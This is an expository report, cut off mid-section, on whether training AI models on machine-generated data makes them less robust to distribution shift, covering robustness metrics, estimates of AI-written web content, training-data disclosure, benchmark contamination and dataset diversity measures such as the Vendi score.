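# Robustness of AI models trained on machine-generated data

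## Machine-generated training data and distribution shift

Machine-generated training data, also called synthetic data, consists of examples that a model, simulator or other program produces, rather than ones that a person writes or a sensor records. In 1987, the team behind Navlab, an early self-driving vehicle, was already training it partly on 1,200 artificial road images. AI companies now use synthetic data on a much larger scale. They deliberately generate text, pictures and worked solutions, and they also collect web pages, a growing share of which AI tools write. One worry is that the resulting models become brittle, doing well on familiar inputs but failing when the inputs change.

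### Training, testing and the night-time camera

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit these examples. For an image classifier, an example is usually a picture with a label such as "pedestrian". A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text (pretraining). Post-training then shapes how the model responds, using chosen questions and answers or scored attempts at tasks. A program that produces training examples is called a generator.

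Suppose a developer trains a classifier to spot pedestrians in clear daytime pictures, then tests it on pictures held back from training. This is an in-distribution test, because the training and test pictures come from the same source. If the classifier is then used on a car that drives at night, the task is the same, but the pictures have lower contrast and glare from headlights on wet road. The difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use is a distribution shift, and a test on night pictures is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated shift.

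Machine-generated data can help a model cope with distribution shift, although it is also suspected of making models less robust. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that YOLOv5s, a small object-detection model, scored 31.8% on night images after training only on daytime images. The score is mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections. The same project used CycleGAN, a model that converts pictures from one style to another, to turn day scenes into night scenes. Augmentation, the addition of altered or generated pictures to the training set, raised the night score to 37.9%.

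Real night footage helps too. *eTraM* (2024), a study of traffic monitoring, trained two kinds of detector on two hours of daytime recordings, and a second copy of each on the same two hours plus 45 minutes recorded at night. The copies trained with night footage did better on unseen night recordings in every comparison, in one case scoring 0.673 against 0.374. They also had more footage in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of night footage.

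Darkness alone does not necessarily reduce a model's performance. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests built from shifts that occur in practice, used a set of driving pictures in which roughly half the training images were not taken in daylight. A model trained to recognise which kinds of object a picture contained did slightly better on non-daytime pictures alone than on a mixture that included daytime ones. Earlier work on harder tasks, such as outlining each object, had found that performance fell at night. The daytime classifier lacked coverage, the extent to which training data includes every kind of case that occurs in use. Much of the argument over machine-generated data is about coverage, since a generator can omit night scenes or produce as many as the developer asks for.

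Nearly every model performs worse under distribution shift, so a drop in performance alone is weak evidence that a model is brittle. Below, a model counts as brittle only if it loses much more performance under a stated shift than a comparable model does.

### Natural change, corruption and attack

A change of source is natural when the world, or the way it is recorded, changes. Examples include a change from day to night, a medical model's move to a hospital with another brand of scanner, and a language model trained on news articles being applied to text messages.

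Corruption is damage to an otherwise familiar input, such as blur or sensor noise in a picture, or typing errors in a question. In an attack, an adversary deliberately searches for an input on which the model fails, for instance by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, or by wording a request to slip past a chatbot's safeguards. A model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail when an attacker makes a tiny change, because random noise hits the model's weak spots only by chance, while the attacker looks for them.

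Researchers often corrupt test pictures with software because that is much cheaper than collecting naturally damaged ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural ones much better than others do. ("Synthetic" here refers to the corruptions, not the training data.) *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had already compared robustness to many artificial and natural shifts, and no artificial shift correlated highly with all of the natural ones. For example, resistance to small pixel attacks correlated with consistency across video frames, but only weakly with performance on newly collected sets of photographs.

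If training on generated pictures protects a model against blur in an experiment, a hospital can conclude very little from that about how the model will perform on images from its new scanner.

### Kinds of machine-generated data

The phrase "synthetic data" covers material of very different origin, and people contribute something to all of it.

| Kind | What the generator does | What still comes from people |
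|---|---|---|
| Simulator renders | A graphics or physics program draws a scene and records the correct labels | The 3D models, the rules for placing objects, the choice of scenes |
| Generated images | An image model draws a picture from a caption or the name of a class | The photographs and captions behind the image model, and usually the prompts or the list of classes |
| Rephrased text | A language model rewrites a human-written document | The source document, the instruction to rewrite, the generator's own training text |
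| Textbook-style text | A language model writes a document from a topic or keyword, with no source document | The list of topics, the prompts, the generator's own training text |
| Distilled answers | One model answers questions and another trains on the answers | Often the questions, and the data behind the answering model |
| On-policy data | The model in training produces its own attempts at its current stage | The tasks, and the answer keys, tests or preferences that decide which attempts count as good |

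The last column shows why different kinds of data can be expected to behave differently. Rephrased text keeps the subject matter of its source documents, so a million varied web pages should still cover a wide range of subjects after a model has rewritten them. Textbook-style text has no source documents, so its range depends on the list of topics and on what the generator tends to write by default. A simulator may not draw on human examples at all, in which case the gaps in its data come from what its designers left out. For example, its pictures will contain no snow if nobody modelled it.

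Distillation can turn a small amount of human-written data into a large training set. Self-Instruct, a method for teaching language models to follow instructions, starts with 175 human-written instructions and uses a model to expand them into 52,000 examples. Experiments are needed to show whether these examples contain much that was not already in the 175 instructions or the generator's own training data.

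On-policy data can include information from outside the generator. For example, a model may write a hundred programs for one task, most of them wrong, and a test that runs them will reject the wrong ones. The remaining programs are better than the model's average output, unlike data that a developer takes from a generator without checking.

These kinds of data overlap. CycleGAN's night scenes, for example, are generated images, but each starts from a real photograph of a street. In that respect, they resemble rephrased text more than images generated from a caption.

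### How much of the web machines now write

Developers can train on machine-generated data without generating any themselves. Many rely on Common Crawl, an archive of the public web to which a nonprofit adds a new snapshot about once a month. Any AI-written page in a snapshot can end up in training data without a label.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, measured how many English-language web pages show signs of AI authorship or editing. The researchers drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran all 490,000 through Open Pangram, a model that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored 0.2 or more. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages did. That sample includes pages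 that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the figure was 35%.

The 35% figure calls for caution because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a readable date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset of the web. Detector error is a smaller problem for the trend, since Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake.

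In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive month by month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the earliest archived copy of each page, kept English text and ran the longest paragraph through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, the detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This is close to Pew's figure, but the two are only loosely comparable because Dolezal and colleagues measured what was new in a given month, while Pew measured everything with a date since late 2022 that was still online a year later.

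The same study found that AI-classified pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the remaining pages, and that months with more AI text showed higher similarity overall. By this measure the web has become measurably less diverse, but its pages still differ greatly in meaning. The AI-classified pages scored 0.070 and the rest 0.053, where 1 would mean identical direction in the model's space of meanings. A test of whether style was becoming more uniform found nothing statistically significant.

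The largest study has the highest estimate for the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used two detectors and corrected for detection errors, estimating false positives mainly from pages older than 2022 and false negatives from texts of known origin. They estimated that about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of English pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

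Visokay and colleagues' estimate of a third is higher than the tenth that Pew found in English pages from the same archive a month earlier. Correcting for missed pages explains only part of the gap. Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks, and correcting for that rate would raise Pew's 10% only to around 14%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed some 40% of captures, and they ran the detector at a looser setting, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. These studies therefore support only a range, from a tenth to a third of English pages.

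Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with substantial AI involvement, across all languages, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Growth was uneven across sites. In August 2026 the share was 11.6% on the few hundred most heavily linked sites, including Wikimedia, 27.5% on the least linked, and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sources will therefore take in less machine text than the average suggests, though many of the pages counted are partly human work.

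### Accidental intake and deliberate use

A developer who deliberately generates training data chooses the generator, the prompts and the amount, and can discard bad examples. When machine-generated text enters the training data accidentally from the web, the developer can only filter it, and often cannot tell which pages a machine wrote. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining, but think post-training will probably be unaffected because developers mostly create new data for it. The concern for pretraining is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output degrade, starting with the loss of rare cases.

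The leading laboratories do not disclose how much generated data they use on purpose. Since August 2025, European Union law has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. But the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explicitly does not require them to disclose the mix of sources, and it lets them report total size in three very broad ranges. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). The template also defines synthetic data more narrowly than this report does. Its definition covers training on another model's outputs, as in distillation, but excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, such as writing descriptions for existing pictures. It is unclear whether the definition covers rephrased web text.

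The companies have disclosed little more than the form requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms the use of synthetic text, images, video and audio, names three of the company's earlier models as generators, and lists purposes such as reasoning, coding and making up for scarce data in some languages, but it does not state what share of the training data is synthetic. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as generators for that same family and also gives no amount. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only types of generator, such as "large language models", although the form asks for names. OpenAI's disclosure under a California law, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, gives even less detail, covering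 synthetic data in one sentence.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the European summaries, gives most of those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a C or C+ for transparency. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries that the group has found and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. With so little disclosure, outsiders cannot trace a released model's weakness under some distribution shift to generated data, so most of the usable evidence has to come from experiments in which the researchers built the training set themselves.

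### What the question has to specify

"Does machine-generated data make models brittle?" has no answer until someone fills in the comparison, the shift and the share.

The choice of baseline misleads readers most when it is unstated. Suppose a developer has 100,000 real photographs and adds 900,000 generated ones. The new model may well be more robust than one trained on the 100,000 photographs alone, but it may be less robust than one trained on a million real photographs. Both results could be correct. The first comparison measures the effect of adding generated data, which matters to a developer who cannot get more photographs. The second measures what is lost by substituting generated data for real data, which is relevant to a web where machine text replaces human text. A matched comparison measures this loss by varying only the origin of the data and keeping size, model and training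 the same.

Researchers have to name the distribution shift they tested, such as day to night, added blur or a particular attack, because robustness to one shift often fails to predict robustness to another. They also have to state the share of training data that was machine-generated, since a finding at 100% may not hold at 30%. That percentage needs a unit, because generated documents can make up half of a collection's documents but only a fifth of its words if they are short. Repetition changes the share too. If a developer trains a model on each human document four times and each generated one once, generated data makes up less of the training than of the collection.

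## How robustness to distribution shift is measured

Researchers usually measure robustness by combining a model's test score on ordinary inputs with its score on shifted inputs. They combine the scores in several ways, and the choice can change which of two models looks more robust.

### A worked example

Suppose model A correctly classifies 80% of daytime pictures and 54% of night pictures, while model B gets 60% and 36% right. These numbers and the fitted line used below are invented.

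The simplest measure is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy

A loses 26 points and B loses 24, so by this measure B is slightly more robust. But B also started from a lower score. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction (forecasting where moving objects will go), gives this as the reason for not relying on the drop alone. It compares each model with a naive predictor, which ignores the map and other moving objects, and with a copy of the model trained without the shift.

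Relative robustness expresses the shifted score as a share of the ordinary one:

relative robustness = shifted accuracy ÷ ordinary accuracy

A keeps 67.5% of its accuracy and B only 60%, which reverses their order. The ratio can also mislead, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no task scores about 50% on any inputs and so has a perfect ratio of 100%. The name "relative robustness" also causes confusion, because *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* uses it for the difference in accuracy on shifted data between a model with a robustness technique and the same model without it.

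Effective robustness compares a model's shifted score with the score one would expect from its ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of many models. If the line is shifted = 0.8 × ordinary − 10, it gives 54% for model A, which is what A scored, so A's effective robustness is 0. For model B it gives 38%, but B scored 36%, so B's effective robustness is −2 points.

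| Measure | Model A | Model B | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | 54% | 36% | Which model makes fewer mistakes at night |
| Accuracy gap | 26 points | 24 points | How many extra mistakes per hundred pictures to expect at night |
| Relative robustness | 67.5% | 60% | How much of its daytime performance a model keeps |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | −2 points | Whether a model does better or worse at night than its daytime score predicts |

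A developer choosing between these models for a night-time camera should choose A, because it makes fewer mistakes at night. A researcher who suspects that B's training data made it brittle needs to measure effective robustness. B scores 18 points below A at night, but its lower daytime accuracy accounts for 16 of them, leaving only 2 that could be due to brittleness from its training data.

### The fitted line

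The same 2020 paper introduced effective robustness. Its 78 standard models were all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on the original ImageNet test against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test built by closely following the original procedure. Every model did worse on the new photographs, and the points fell almost exactly on a line. Among the more accurate models, those that stood out had trained on far more data, and they were only 1 to 2 points above the line. One model with a very large training set fell slightly below it. Compared with these differences, a 2-point deficit like B's is not negligible.

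In practice, researchers do not fit a straight line to raw percentages, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. They first stretch the scale, for instance with the logit function:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On the logit scale, the distance from 90% to 99% is about the same as the distance from 50% to 90%. The researchers fit w and b in logit(shifted) = w × logit(ordinary) + b, then convert the predicted accuracy back into a percentage before subtracting it from the measured accuracy on shifted data.

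Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and to other shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The pattern takes its name from their title. They also trained models on random subsets of a dataset, from 1% to 80% of it. Models trained on smaller subsets were less accurate but stayed on the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise treats it as important that effective robustness does not change when only the size of the training set does. So if a model trained on generated pictures falls well below the line, a shortage of pictures is an unlikely explanation, and the kind of pictures is a more likely one.

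Language models show a similar regularity. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of accuracy. It plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), and the points followed smooth curves. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size or basic architecture hardly moved it. The training sets were web and mixed text collections, so the experiment doesn't directly show how generated text affects the curve, but the same design would work for testing that.

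### Where the line fails

Under some shifts, ordinary accuracy predicts almost nothing about accuracy on the shifted data, so no usable line relates the two and an effective-robustness figure would mean little. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

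Models that perform better in distribution sometimes perform worse out of distribution, as reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data can cause this when the inputs also contain nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. Generated data could plausibly introduce such noise, for example when an image model draws the wrong object for a caption.

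Even a good fit between ordinary and shifted accuracy can hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted tests for subsets on which higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across a full set of 71,433 chest X-rays, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Models that had improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

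Although a search designed to find such subsets will tend to find something, the researchers chose the subsets using one group of models and checked them on another. Neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified images showed the same reversal. The size of the problem varied widely. In PACS, a test that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset was only 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that popular benchmarks show a neat line because they omit the shifts that do harm.

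The most relevant difficulty for machine-generated data is deciding what counts as an ordinary input. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC was.

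The reversal has a simple cause. A model scores poorly on an "ordinary" test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a poor shifted score, which the model then beats. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one for each training source:

logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(ordinary₁) + w₂ × logit(ordinary₂) + b

On one small-image test, this cut the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6. Comparisons between models trained on photographs and models trained on generated pictures have the same problem. If the only ordinary test uses real photographs, a model trained on generated pictures can look more robust than it is.

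### Weak groups, overconfidence and unfamiliar inputs

A model can have a respectable average on shifted inputs and still fail badly on some of them. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups that the researcher has defined, such as hospitals or regions of the world:

worst-group accuracy = min(accuracy of group 1, …, accuracy of group k)

Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), text classifiers learned from examples in which a cue about an actor tended to go with the correct label. The ordinarily trained classifier scored 87.0% when the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% without the cue and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. A method meant to discourage such shortcuts scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% in the same conditions. Ordinary training was 3 points better on the simple average of the three conditions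 but almost 10 points worse in the worst one. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists similar shortcuts in other work, including image backgrounds and clinical rules of thumb. Worst-group accuracy is limited because someone has to identify the right groups beforehand and small groups give noisy scores.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

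ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If model A remains 80% confident on average while its accuracy falls to 54% at night, its ECE at night is at least 26 points. A user could not tell from the model's confidence that it had become less reliable. But ECE values are hard to compare across papers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of openly available language models, one choice about how to normalise the probabilities changed the ECE by about 15 points on average.

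A system can also cope with a shift by recognising an unfamiliar input and passing it to a person. To test this recognition, researchers give each input a familiarity score and check how well the scores separate ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. This is useful because, according to the survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a single cut-off that separates the two groups perfectly is often unrealistic.

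A deployed system still needs a cut-off. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) assumes one that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through:

FPR95 = unfamiliar inputs accepted ÷ all unfamiliar inputs

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the test includes. In one comparison, the detector wrongly accepted 37% of unfamiliar inputs that had nothing in common with the training pictures, and 74% of those that shared a misleading feature the model had learned to rely on. A detector that easily rejects pictures of something completely different may therefore miss the unfamiliar inputs that most resemble its training data.

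### Shifts that grow in steps

All the measures above treat a shift as present or absent, although a shift such as snow can be mild or severe. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on shifts that grow in steps. It uses small add-ons for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that are trained to push a picture towards a certain style or kind of weather, and increases the strength of each add-on to make the shift more severe. The published test has 14 shifts, such as heavy snow, fog, cartoon and painting style, at five levels of severity. Including the unshifted versions, it contains 192,168 pictures of objects from 100 ImageNet classes.

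The team tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with the severity of the shift. Under the painting shift, ViT, a standard design for image models, beat the other designs when the effect was weak but did worse when it was strong. Under the cartoon shift, the ranking stayed the same at every severity.

The study's summary figure hides this because it is an average over all shifts. For each shift, it divides the extra errors a model makes by the extra errors made by AlexNet, an older classifier. ViT's average is 0.926, the worst of the five designs compared, even though it did best on mildly painted pictures. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each severity. They also record failure points, the lowest severity at which a model gets a given picture wrong. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but most failures on cartoon-style pictures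 came at around the same severity, possibly because classifiers began to label the pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

The test pictures are themselves machine-generated, and a strong effect can distort an object until it no longer belongs to its class, so misclassifying it is not a real failure. The team filtered out such pictures automatically, and a user study estimated that they made up about 1% of those left. The generated weather also reduced accuracy less than real weather did. One classifier stayed near 95% accuracy until the effect was fairly strong, and at every strength it did better than on real photographs of bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. Real shifts tend to occur together. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and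 colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models and found that several shifts at once usually did more damage than one. They also found that a model which improved under one shift tended to improve under others. This is more hopeful than the 2020 study of ImageNet models, which found weak links between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones.

### Designing a matched comparison

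None of these measures can isolate the effect of generated data if the models differ in other ways. Such differences can easily mislead, as they did in research on methods meant to help models cope with new sources of data. Earlier papers had compared these methods using different datasets, architectures and ways of choosing the final model. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared them under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, carefully executed ordinary training performed as well as the best of them.

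A matched comparison of human and generated data needs examples on the same subjects, as well as equal model size, computation and number of examples. If the human-written documents cover law, cooking and football while the generated ones are mostly about science, the choice of topics could explain any difference in robustness. However, matching topics also removes one way that generated data might reduce robustness, which is by covering a narrow range of subjects. Where resources allow, researchers should run one version with matched topics and another with the generator's default output, and measure the diversity of both datasets.

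Researchers need to train each version several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The tumour classifiers' scores on shifted data ranged from 50% to 95%, so one run per dataset could make either dataset look better. Researchers also need to try several shares of generated data, such as 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%.

The test inputs should come from people or sensors. A test made of generated pictures, such as CNS-Bench, could favour a model trained on Stable Diffusion's output, because the pictures resemble that model's training data. Researchers should also settle every training choice before they look at the shifted test, because repeated tuning against it turns it into a kind of training data.

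Robustness scores can also depend on pretrained weights, the values a model brings from earlier training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that a standard protocol in the field does not explicitly deal with these weights. A model that starts from them may already have seen the kind of picture that the test treats as unseen. Training on generated images can create a similar but less visible advantage. The image generator may have learned from a vast number of photographs, so a classifier trained on its pictures benefits indirectly from photographs that the comparison model never had. A fair report has to disclose this advantage, even where nobody can correct for it.

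### When the model has already seen the test

The last requirement of a matched comparison, keeping test items out of training, is very hard to meet for language models because they learn from huge collections of web text that developers seldom publish. A set of unusual programming problems may look like an out-of-distribution test to the person who wrote it even though the training data contains very similar problems.

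For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They looked through all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for items that set the same task as a test question in different words or code. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the competition site Codeforces. Developers' filters mostly look for matching text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs of test questions and reworded versions. The post-training data also contained about half of one logic test word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected.

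The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 clean examples each. In a second, contaminated run, they replaced 500 of the examples with reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half, which had no reworded copies in training, the contaminated run scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean run. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean run's score fell during training. Comparing two runs from the same starting model is a sound way to handle unknown earlier exposure to the test questions, since that exposure affects both runs equally.

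Rephrased text is likely to make the problem worse. A program that rewrites web pages will also rewrite any test questions on them, and a filter that looks for the original wording will miss the new versions. Spiesberger and colleagues expect their figures to be too low for closed models, partly because developers now reword text on a large scale.

A test can leak through the generator even if the model being trained never sees a test question, reworded or otherwise. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained a "teacher" model on the answers to GPQA, a hard science test. They then trained a tiny "student" on a separate set of medical questions, using the teacher's scores for each possible answer. The student reached 74% on GPQA, against 26% for the same kind of model without the contaminated teacher. The effect was much smaller in larger, more modern students,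 which scored between 30% and 39%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that such knowledge can pass even through meaningless sequences of numbers. In a matched comparison, this kind of leakage would inflate the score of the model trained on generated data. Researchers could not detect it by searching that model's training set, and would have to know what the generator had learned from.

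One way around the problem is to test on facts that did not exist when training ended. *CLINIC* (2025), a medical benchmark, used the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the training cutoff of the models it examined. Such a test is uncontaminated at first, but becomes less reliable once new models train on newer data. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second, related test alongside the main one. A gain on the main test alone suggests that the model is familiar with that test. For this comparison to work, the model must score clearly above chance on the second test, which Olmo 3 did not do on their control for MuSR. The results can also be ambiguous, since training on reworded MBPP problems in their experiment also raised the score on another programming test from 55% to 67%.

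Other researchers reword the test questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting a model's average accuracy across wordings, along with how often it is right under every wording and under at least one, because accuracy on one fixed wording can hide unstable answers. These figures may add less information than one would expect. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions from six datasets, using 24 versions of each question, and found that task performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. However, two models whose scores on a reading test differed by one point gave consistent answers to 78% and 56% of the questions. All 24 versions kept the question's meaning, so the result does not extend to shifts that change the task's content. Rewording also cannot expose leaked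 test questions if the training data contained reworded copies of them, because a model that has learned from many versions of a question may well answer all of them consistently.

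## How input diversity is measured and what it predicts

Input diversity is how much the inputs in a dataset differ in ways that matter to the task. Low diversity is one of the main ways generated data might make a model brittle, and a developer can measure it before training. The measurement is useful only if it predicts how well the trained model will perform under distribution shift, and some measures predict this much better than others.

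A set of road pictures can be diverse in three ways: it can contain many kinds of scene, have similar numbers of each kind, and include kinds that are very unlike one another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) calls these variety, balance and disparity, following a scheme from outside machine learning. A million sunny motorway pictures plus one each of snow, fog and darkness have some variety but almost no balance.

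### Words, distances and named attributes

The cheapest measures for text count sequences of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the car stopped" contains two 2-grams. One standard measure divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number. Another is entropy, which is high when many n-grams are about equally common and low when a few dominate:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of n-gram i among all the n-grams in the dataset. Researchers also run the text through a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. All these methods measure variety in wording, not meaning. "The physician was late" and "The doctor did not arrive on time" have no 2-grams in common, so a dataset that repeatedly rephrased the same few facts could still look diverse.

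Other measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts or pictures, with similar lists for items of similar content. The most common, mean pairwise distance, is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of items. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, showed that such an average becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. Suppose a large dataset has equal numbers of each kind of item, and the distance is 1 between items of different kinds and 0 between items of the same kind. The average is about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.98 with fifty and 0.99 with a hundred, so a generator that lost half of a hundred kinds would lower it by only about 0.01.

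Average distance can also be high when a dataset contains duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules. One ranked among the most diverse by average distance even though its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

If developers know what ought to vary, they can label each example and calculate entropy over the labels. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) does this for data used to test AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. In a set of sightseeing requests, a label might combine "museum" with "Austin". The share pᵢ then refers to label combinations instead of n-grams, and the entropy can be at most ln C, where C is the number of possible combinations. These scores are easy to interpret, and developers can see which combinations are missing. But the method cannot reveal a gap in an attribute that nobody labeled.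 For example, if a team labels its road pictures only by weather and time of day, the entropy will not show that every road is straight.

### The Vendi score

Ecologists convert entropy into an effective number of species by taking its exponential. With four equally common species, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective number is 4. If one species dominates, the number falls towards 1. The Vendi score extends this idea to datasets without species or labels, using only the similarities between items.

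The researcher first chooses a similarity function, which must give 1 when it compares an item with itself. For n items, the similarities fill an n × n table, K. The next step is to divide K by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, and each gives the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

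Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A zero eigenvalue contributes nothing to the sum. Four items are enough to show how the score behaves:

| Four items | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All completely different | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Three identical, one different | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | about 1.75 | 0.5 |
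| Every pair half similar | 5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | about 2.93 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the entropy is −(3/4 × ln 3/4 + 1/4 × ln 1/4), or about 0.562, so the score is exp(0.562), or about 1.75. The dataset has two kinds of item, but its score is below 2 because one kind is three times as common as the other. The last two rows have the same mean pairwise distance, although one of those datasets consists mostly of copies.

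Friedman and Dieng used the score to compare pictures from six image generators with the photographs the generators were trained on. They tested each generator on two datasets, and its pictures always scored lower than the originals. The gap was smallest for pictures of cats, where the generated pictures scored 14.91 and the originals 15.12. It was largest for small pictures from ImageNet, where the scores were 12.71 and 43.93. All six generators are now old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current ones.

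The Vendi score works with any suitable similarity function. For agents' tool calls, Wang and colleagues base similarity on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of calls into another. They found that no single metric fully described the quality of generated test data, and report Vendi scores alongside checks of whether the tool calls complete the task.

### What changes a diversity score

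Su and colleagues tested 21 measures that use embeddings, including the Vendi score. They built series of five datasets in which only variety, only balance or only disparity increased. They scored each measure by the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the five datasets and the correct ranking. This correlation runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

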